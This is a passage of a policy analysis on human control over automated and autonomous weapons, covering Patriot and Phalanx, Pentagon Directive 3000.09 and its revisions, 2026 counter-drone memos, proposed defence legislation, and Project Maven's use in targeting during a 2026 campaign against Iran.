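Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have made human control meaningless in some attacks. As designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, with seconds to judge calculations they could not follow. Armed forces came to treat this as normal without debating it. Negotiators discussing "meaningful human control" over future weapons may therefore be starting from the low standard that armed forces already accept for existing ones.

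The authors would require an operator to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation outside, and to be able to question the machine's choice. A stop button alone would not be enough. Hawley's experience supports them. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he saw officials treat the requirement as met by "a warm body" at the console.

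Their evidence for a gradual decline in human control is less convincing. Phalanx could track and fire automatically when it entered service in 1980, so its operators had little control from the start. The accidents they study also differ from one another. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire. It is uncertain which mode the crews were using when a Buk missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and an Iranian Tor system shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020. Iran's explanation that the crew mistook the plane for a cruise missile suggests the Tor was in manual mode. These cases show that air-defence crews make fatal mistakes when they have little time and poor information, but only the Patriot incidents are closely tied to automatic operation.

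Defenders of supervised systems can reply that closer human control may be worse. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a case where keeping a person in the loop can work less well than leaving one out. Hawley agrees that a mass ballistic-missile attack could overwhelm crews who insisted on controlling each shot. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, adds that every machine's autonomy has limits, which fits a gun that fires only at certain tracks inside a set zone.

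The safety record also partly supports the systems' defenders. Short-range naval guns like Phalanx have been in service for more than forty years, and none of the disasters that Bode and Watts examine in detail involved one. However, ministries and manufacturers rarely publicise failed tests, and an accident count means little without the number of hours the systems spent in automatic mode. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* attributes the rarity of mistaken shootdowns by the United States and its allies to their air superiority since 1991. If that is right, the record partly reflects how seldom their crews had to shoot at aircraft.

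The reply is strongest for a ship under missile attack and weaker for a battery with many friendly aircraft overhead, where the operator has to notice a rare machine error after hours without incident.

### The counter-drone memos of 2026

On 2 October 2026 the Pentagon released a memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on faster approval of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it was dated 28 September and told officials to treat delay as an operational risk. A news summary, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), lists the approvals it affects:

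- **Authority to operate**, the permission to run software on military networks, should take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have passed testing.
- **Radio spectrum** requests get a review of the process, with recommendations for speeding it up.
- **Weapons safety** reviews happen only once for a given system, configuration and type of use, unless a significant change brings a new risk.
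- **Legal reviews** should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need.

The rules make it easier to approve a request than to refuse it. Officials who refuse must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's counter-drone work. If officials have not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Officials may also grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

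A "corrected copy" dated 5 November followed. It mainly changed who handles the legal work, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The original had assigned legal support to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's new portfolio managers. It had also placed the task force under the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, a post Hegseth had created earlier in the year (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The corrected copy removed both statements, along with a line about coordinating a fielding review with the deputy's help. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes.

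Neither version of the memo changes the human role in an engagement. The first expressly left the rules for operational use unchanged, and the reported corrections concern lawyers and reporting lines. The memos could still affect how well officials understand a weapon before crews use it. Patriot became more dangerous when crews used an existing mode in a different setting. Under the new safety rule, such a change would require a new review only if officials recognised it as a new configuration or use case, or as a material change that created a new risk.

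### What became of the limits

According to Hawley's account, Patriot was used in automatic mode despite Army guidance against it, and the Army did not openly revise that guidance, though an internal manual may record a formal change. In 2003, Patriot also exceeded the limit on its targets by mistake. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it shot down two that the software had labelled as missiles. The reliability of a limit on targets therefore depends on how well the machine can recognise them.

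The Air Force still controlled Patriot launches in 2017, so that limit held at least until then. If anyone had ever meant to confine Phalanx to ships, that limit was revised openly, since the manufacturer advertises a land version. The British assurance that a person authorises every Phalanx shot cannot be checked from public records, which do not show how crews use the automatic mode or what the ministry counts as authorisation.

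## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A missile that searched for enemy trucks on its own would need this approval, but Patriot's automatic mode does not need it to defend a base against incoming missiles, even though it has just as much autonomy. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often describe it in those ways.

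### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It lists laser guidance as an example of guidance by hand, so it would probably exclude the Hellfire missiles that Predator crews steered with a laser spot.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons covered by the directive must pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat them. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get more input from the operator. Their controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the machine performs, and how to switch functions on and off.

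The directive does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, as the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in 2022 in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Even autonomous weapons that attack people are not banned, though they cannot use the exemptions for defensive weapons and must go through senior review.

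The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, but the belief that it does is understandable. A person does choose the targets for most weapons, and the directive gives program managers a reason to keep it that way, because weapons whose operators select every target are exempt from the senior review. A manager in a hurry will probably prefer that design, but one who wants more autonomy can request it through the review.

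### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "target selection" but not its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The closest thing to an official definition is in an August 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. According to the paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term, and there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

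The directive requires human judgement about the use of force in general, not necessarily about each shot. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and whether its use would be lawful. On this reading, a ship's captain exercises judgement by switching on an automatic gun when missiles are approaching and no friendly aircraft are near, even though the gun selects each target. A captain who left the same gun running in a crowded harbour, without checking what was in the air, probably would not be exercising enough judgement.

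There are sensible reasons to leave the phrase loose. Requiring a person to approve every shot would disable the ship's gun when the crew needed it most, and it might do little good elsewhere if the person approved whatever the screen showed. But a flexible standard is hard to violate. Outsiders would need the reviewers' reasons for accepting a weapon to judge whether it met the standard, and the department does not normally publish those reasons.

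### Who signs, and when

The under secretary of defence for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and upkeep, must also approve fielding.

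In the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering development, and in others after a preliminary design review. A service can therefore build and test an early autonomous prototype without approval from anyone on the list. Fielding, however, covers any weapon available for operational use, including a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling the weapon experimental. The Predator went to Bosnia from a demonstration program of roughly that kind.

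At the first stage, the reviewers examine the design and plans to check that commanders will be able to exercise judgement, that the targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second stage, tests must have covered realistic conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The service must also be monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Such a check could have helped Patriot crews in 2003, when they had trained for missile attacks but were working in airspace crowded with allied aircraft.

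The Pentagon created a working group in 2023 to support the reviewers. DefenseScoop reported at the time that its members came from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal affairs and from the Joint Staff. The group also advises the services on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when they ask. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the senior reviewers would still make the decision.

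Four types of weapon are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on them against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

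The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. The distinction is not always clear, since a small boat is equipment but usually has people aboard.

The military services make the initial decision on whether an exemption applies. The directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition office to ensure that the services document this decision before formal development and again before fielding. It does not require the services to publish the document or send it to the senior reviewers.

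The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the review may request a waiver. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts.

The directive also requires testing after changes to semi-autonomous weapons, so new software can need testing even when it does not need a new senior review. The tests are meant to ensure that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service counts changes that result from machine learning among those that require testing, so a weapon that kept learning after delivery might need repeated tests.

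### A loitering munition before and after an update

In a hypothetical case, the Army buys a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target and explodes. In the first version, an operator watches the drone's video and marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows that vehicle and steers itself into it. This version is a semi-autonomous weapon because the operator chose the individual target and the machine only tracked it and steered. The Army has to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, but the weapon does not need the senior review.

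After the supplier sends an update, the operator draws a box on a map, picks "military truck" from a menu and launches. The munition searches the box, compares what its sensors detect with stored examples, and dives at the truck that matches best. The airframe and warhead are unchanged, but the weapon is now autonomous because the operator has chosen only a place and a type of target, and under the directive a type of target does not count as a "specific target group".

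Adding an abort button would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need the review, because supervised weapons are exempt only when used for defense and this one is used to attack. A munition that kept the old mode alongside the new one would also need the review.

The Army's lawyers might have a stronger argument based on intention. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous one by what it "is intended" to do. If the Army installed the update but ordered crews never to open the new menu, the lawyers could say that nobody intended the weapon to act autonomously. The weapon's semi-autonomous status would then depend on that order. The directive does forbid regional commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without approval, so lifting the order would, at least formally, require a review.

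A smaller update would not change the weapon's category. Suppose the operator circles a convoy of four trucks on the video and the munition picks which one to hit. The operator has selected a discrete group, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If the trucks split up before the munition arrives, the classification becomes arguable, as it was for the scattered tanks in the case Just Security described.

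It may also be unclear when the first approval for an update is due, though the approval before fielding is harder to miss. Outside the largest programs, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, which a software update may never have.

A witness on the ground could not tell the two versions apart, since in both cases a drone circles and then hits a truck. The test records would show the difference. Engineers describe the software as a set of operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and a "state transition matrix" records how the weapon can move between them. The original version can go from searching to attacking only after an operator has marked a vehicle, while the updated version can do so on its own. The training manual, the control screen and a revised exemption document would also show the change, but outsiders seldom see any of this evidence.

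### The 2012 and 2023 texts

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive have the same structure, and Pentagon officials played down the differences. One called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. The legal publication Lawfare also described the new text as close in substance to the original, but clearer about which weapons need more scrutiny. These assessments are fair for the main approval route, but a closer comparison of the two texts shows several smaller changes.

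| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Exempt supervised defence | Crewed bases and platforms | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and defence by weapons located elsewhere on a network |
| Loss of radio contact | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No matching sentence |
| Waiver of the legal review | Not allowed | No such exception |
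| Request for a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Four officials, joined by "or" |
| Changed software | Compulsory regression test | "Best-available" methods, with more left to the test director |
| AI | No specific rules | Testing rules and ethical principles |

When an enemy jams the link to an armed drone, the operator can no longer choose targets, and a designer may want the drone to choose new ones itself. The 2012 rule about lost radio contact required designers of semi-autonomous weapons to prevent this. Under the 2023 text, a drone meant to pick new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and need senior review. But the directive no longer explicitly requires designers of semi-autonomous drones to plan for jamming.

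Dropping the exception for legal reviews has a limited effect, because another part of the 2023 text still makes the services responsible for a legal review of every such weapon they buy or modify. A waiver of the senior review leaves that duty in place and removes only the reviewers' check that the lawyers have finished.

The 2012 directive required testing of every new operating state and regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. The 2023 version left much of this to the test director, who could therefore ask for less. But it also requires tests of whether AI is robust, and it lists changes in missions, environments and targets that send an approved weapon back for senior review. That would make it harder for a service expanding a weapon's role to argue that the old approval still applied.

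### Whether any weapon has gone through the review

In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the deputy secretary had waived it for those that were.

If no weapon had qualified for review, there could be several reasons. The services may have stayed away from autonomous designs to avoid the review, in which case the directive restrained them without anyone applying it. They may have developed weapons close to the directive's definition of autonomous and classified them as semi-autonomous. Or their autonomous projects may not have reached formal development. A count of zero would therefore not show whether the directive restrained the services or they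 worked around it.

Officials became less forthcoming after that. On 30 January 2023, five days after the new version took effect, a Pentagon official briefing civil society groups would not say whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process, according to Human Rights Watch. Breaking Defense called the department's recent statements "more ambiguous" than the one in 2019. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

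In the same year as the spokesperson's statement, the Army issued a notice inviting outside experts to help with ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, which was meant to help the crews of ground combat vehicles find and engage targets faster. Press reports described the project as a plan for tanks that would kill on their own. The Army then added a statement to the notice that Directive 3000.09 still applied and that the notice did not change Pentagon policy on autonomy.

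With the addition, the Army answered the charge that it was ignoring the rules, but it did not say who would decide to fire, which was what had alarmed people. The directive allows a weapon to choose its own targets if the senior reviewers approve it. The Army could have set a capability limit by writing that ATLAS would never fire without a soldier's decision, and a later reader could have checked the finished system against that sentence.

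### The update that President Trump ordered

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update the directive. As of early December 2026, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest one available to the public. The department may be late, or it may have signed an update without releasing it.

The memorandum gives only rough guidance on what the update should contain. The update must provide for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, testing rigorously, and using AI that people can monitor and correct. An official could cite the first aim to justify shortening the senior review, or the other two to justify adding tests to it. The order does not mention "appropriate levels of human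 judgment" or tell the secretary to remove the phrase.

People in Washington disagreed about how far to trust the department. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, told NOTUS that he feared a rushed policy that would take people out of decisions to kill, and he had written to Hegseth asking what was going into the update. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried about the directive because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should use the moment to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

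Republican Senator Mike Rounds said that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. The memorandum addresses this with a yearly review, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly revision would keep the text closer to the technology, but it would also give programs a chance each year to have a limit changed instead of meeting it.

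### What Congress must be told

Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to report changes to the directive to the defence committees within 30 days. If the department has signed a new version, the committees should know or find out soon, even if the public does not. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

Waivers had no such rule until section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* says the secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, so a committee could in principle release the main part. The section also adds legal reviews to the annual reports.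 It covers any successor to the directive, so the department cannot avoid the duty by renaming the policy.

These laws do not require the Army to report its decision on whether an update has moved the loitering munition into a new category. If the Army decides that the munition is still semi-autonomous, it has not changed the directive, needs no waiver and would have no reason to list the munition among its lethal autonomous weapons. The committees would learn of the decision only if they asked or someone told them. An annual list of exemption decisions would be more useful to them than another report on waivers, because waivers may be rare.

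### The proposals for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to move much of the directive into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would codify the senior review and set standards for testing, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its prohibitions include letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's test office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, would check that weapons behave as expected.

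The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Read literally, the supervision requirement might exclude a munition that flies beyond radio contact and picks its own target, which the directive would allow after review. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it presumably did not mean to rule out a large class of weapons. The record-keeping requirement would help investigators most, because they could compare the targets the system selected with those the operator had approved.

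Commanders would also have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Small Wars Journal traces that language to Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot. It quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a Georgian professor, who sees the language as a response to fears that autonomous weapons will kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker. Responsibility differs from judgement, though, because a commander can be answerable for an attack without having had the time or information to judge it beforehand.

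The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. It directs the department to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues. The subcommittee's text includes this in a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems".

Neither version is law. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate committee sent its bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, 2026, *Senate Bill 4784*). In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the separate spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the defence act by that Senate number. As of early December, there was no sign of a Senate floor vote or an agreed text. Recent defence acts have usually become law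 in December, so this is not especially late. Negotiators could still drop or weaken the Senate's provisions.

### Whether targeting software should be covered

The directive doesn't cover decision-support software, even if a commander follows nearly all of its suggestions. The House committee's draft would change this by asking for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

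Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said the Pentagon had used AI heavily to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, and that planners now ask it which targets to attack and with what, as well as how to carry out a particular strike. A human planning staff includes many specialists who can catch one another's errors. Software may take the same factors into account, but an officer can rarely trace how it reached its answer.

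CSIS would go further and treat the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and planning software can do most of this identification before an operator sees anything. A missile that then hits the chosen building is semi-autonomous, and nobody has to review the software and missile together.

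However, the senior review would be a poor fit for such software. Its designers had in mind weapons with fixed functions that could be tested on a range. Planning software may change every few weeks and serve dozens of weapons, and the three senior Pentagon officials would be too busy to examine each version. The House wording is also very broad, since even a digital map can "support" a decision to use force. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, thought the use of AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that the Pentagon would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

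The House draft calls for guidelines and does not expressly require software to go through the senior review, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guidelines could require a record of the software's recommendations, how often officers rejected them and how long each decision took. An auditor could then check whether people were still choosing the targets, without anyone having to settle whether the software is a weapon.

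### How the directive's limits fared

The Pentagon revised the directive's limits in 2023, including the rule on lost radio contact, and published both versions. Public records do not show whether the services have submitted every weapon that needed senior review. The 2019 statement gives a count of zero, but not the exemption decisions behind it. Public records are also not enough to check the defence official's 2026 assurance that a human has always been in the loop, or to check ATLAS, whose amended notice cited the directive without stating what the machine would not do.

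## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to wartime targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 as a small Pentagon team whose software was meant to find objects in drone video. In 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a much larger system that grew out of the project, to help choose and attack targets in Iran. Both the original software and the later system support human decisions. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that plans and advises would fall under Directive 3000.09, so any limits on Maven have to come mainly from elsewhere.

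### What the founding memo allowed

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, created the project on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and $70 million, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*.

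The team's first task under Work's memo was to automate, or help people with, the processing of video from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State group. Its software would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. For this, the team had to organise data labelling, find enough computing power, and add the algorithms to existing military programs in 90-day rounds. Work wanted to reduce the analysts' workload, produce more usable intelligence and "enhance military decision-making".

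The memo did not set a capability limit. It does not mention strikes or forbid using the software's detections for them. The team was to label video first and, once that work succeeded, move on to "other defense intelligence mission areas". Maven therefore did not outgrow its mandate when it expanded beyond labelling video.

The word "intelligence" is the only limit a strict reader might find in the memo. Finding an enemy missile launcher is intelligence work, but an operations staff usually chooses which unit should fire at it. The memo neither gave Maven that second job nor ruled it out, and Work intended to replace the memo with a fuller policy document within three months.

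Officials were more restrictive in public. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who led the team, told a technology conference in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. This forecast was vague, so it is hard to say when it would have stopped applying. Cukor said that the software would complement the human operator and would start with 38 classes of objects. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also linked the project to weapons, saying that people and computers together would help "weapon systems to detect objects".

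Breaking Defense (2017) assured readers that the project was not an AI "with its finger on the launch button". That was accurate but ruled out very little, because software can do nearly everything that comes before a launch without controlling the launch itself.

Google, an early supplier, said in 2018 that its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. That assurance was difficult to keep because Google could not control how the military used what the software detected. An officer could use the same detection of a truck to steer a convoy away from it or to bomb it. Google left the project after its employees protested.

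### How Maven grew

The early algorithms reached the field quickly, and the Bulletin reported that forces were already using them against the Islamic State. The program's function changed more with the Maven Smart System, which the American data-analysis company Palantir developed. The system combines information from many sources on a shared map and helps headquarters staff work through the steps of an attack.

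The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the system in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose its targets.

That year the Pentagon also broke up the original project. It moved most of the work to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, and to its own Chief Digital and AI Office, while the intelligence under secretary's office kept some duties. All three have since been "largely tight-lipped" about Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*. Less information about Maven was therefore made public from about the time the software moved closer to strike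 decisions.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 2026 Maven used radar signals, satellite images and electronic communications as well as drone video. The Pentagon has openly connected Maven with attacks since at least 2024. That year, according to the Wikipedia copy, the system supported the targeting of American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen and helped locate hostile vessels in the Red Sea.

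Much of the later growth was in the number of users. The table draws on the sources above and on three trade-press reports: *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region or for a function such as transport.

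| Date | Who could use the Maven Smart System | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | One Army corps, as an experiment | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| May 2024 | Thousands of users at five combatant commands, under a new contract | Albon |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 active users of Maven, over twice as many as in January | DefenseScoop |
| August 2025 | Dozens of Marine Corps units, on one secret network | Terrill |
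| Early 2026 | Every combatant command | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| October 2026 | The whole Marine Corps, including reserves, on any network they may use | Terrill |
| November 2026 | Poland signs a contract for the software | Adamowski |

Maven can gain users without gaining autonomy. Marines, for example, now file situation reports through Maven instead of using the old manual process, and this gives the system no role in an attack. But *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. An officer who doubts what Maven shows may therefore have fewer separate systems to check it against.

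### What the contracts prove

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System with a ceiling of $480 million. A year later it added $795 million, raising the ceiling to $1.275 billion through May 2029. Only Palantir bid. The Army separately arranged a $99.8 million contract to extend the system beyond the combatant commands, according to *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025).

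Those sums are spending ceilings, not amounts spent. When the ceiling rose, an Army official told DefenseScoop that the Army was preparing for future demand and that "No acquisition decisions have been made". HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, a contract-database entry last updated in September 2025, lists about $329 million as committed by then, roughly a quarter of the new ceiling and still well below the old one.

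According to the contract notice, the extra $795 million was for software licences. This probably means the Pentagon expected many more people to use the system. The figures do not show whether the software gained new functions in 2025.

Reports also disagree about when Maven became a program of record. Maher called it one in May 2025, but ten months later Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out to make it one.

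The two reports refer to different programs. Project Maven, which belonged to NGA, was a program of record by May 2025 at the latest. Maher describes the Maven Smart System as part of that project's "ecosystem" and still calls it a prototype. Feinberg's memo made Palantir's Maven Smart System itself a program of record in 2026.

Feinberg argued that the new status would bring stable funding. The status does not authorise the system to do anything new, but it probably makes the system harder to cancel. It could also help outsiders a little, since a program with its own budget line is easier to follow from year to year.

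### From a detection to a proposed strike

If a drone films a missile launcher under some trees, image-recognition software marks and labels the shape on the video. The Maven Smart System then places the object on the shared map, where an analyst can compare it with radar signals from the same spot or an earlier satellite photograph. These steps are still close to the task that Work set in 2017.

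In the next steps, which are newer, a user can ask the system to list targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries or communications sites, and rank them by importance. Klare dates some of this ability to late 2024, when the system incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. For each target, the system can then suggest which friendly unit is best placed to attack, with what munition and from what direction. Other tools estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

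Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that a commander picks a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen. Commanders had once consulted eight or nine systems, he said, and could now go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that software of this type can also write the order in the right format and send it to the unit. After the strike, Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

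People therefore approve the target and the plan of attack, but they do not approve the ranking in the same way, because an officer who accepts the fifth item on a list has seen only the software's selection, in the software's order. If the software missed a target or ranked a doubtful one too high, the officer may have no reason to notice. Staff officers used to do much of this sorting and matching themselves. Moving this work to software expands the software's autonomy, even if a person has made every final decision.

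### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most frequently repeated claim about the Maven Smart System is that it lets about 20 people do work that once took about 2,000. The claim comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, where, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a team of 20 did targeting work in 2022 that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They rely on an earlier analysis by their centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

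The corps was planning Army fires (artillery and missiles). Planning air attacks is considerably more complex and normally starts 72 hours ahead, because someone also has to arrange the planes and crews. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat a similar saving in air planning as something the armed forces could still achieve with the right software. The ratio of 20 to 2,000 therefore may not apply to the air campaign in Iran.

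The claim also compares two years almost two decades apart. Computers, communications and weapons all improved between them, so some of the saving would probably have come without Maven. The ratio measures only staff numbers, so it would be the same if a team of 20 found the same targets but made more errors.

A staff of 20 has far fewer people to spot mistakes, though large staffs miss them too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and that an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Judging whether a smaller staff is riskier requires comparing error rates, and there is very little public evidence for doing so.

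### The 2026 campaign in Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

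Stanley later stated in a sworn declaration that, with the help of AI, American forces had aimed more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days, Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reported. According to Terrill, officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb those targets. These are strong claims that the system played a large part, but they do not show how many targets the software first proposed and how many planners had chosen before the war and only managed through Maven.

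"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper said on 11 March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to a CNN story carried by the local station KTVZ. According to the same story, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

The pace of the campaign does not by itself refute these statements. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which seven reviewers at a time, working in shifts, could finish in a day. Spending an hour on each would require 42 reviewers at a time, and Central Command could have found that many officers. But a careful review may need new images or a call to another agency, and a reviewer under pressure may skip both.

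RUSI's researchers conclude that the degree of human oversight in Iran "remains unclear". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality" if people relied on the machine's output. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon could answer them by releasing the time officers spent on each target and the share of suggestions they rejected, but neither figure is public.

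General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Software that processes more of this information could reveal a school as well as a missile battery. That is a fair argument for Maven, provided that the data are up to date and someone has time to review what the software finds.

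### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

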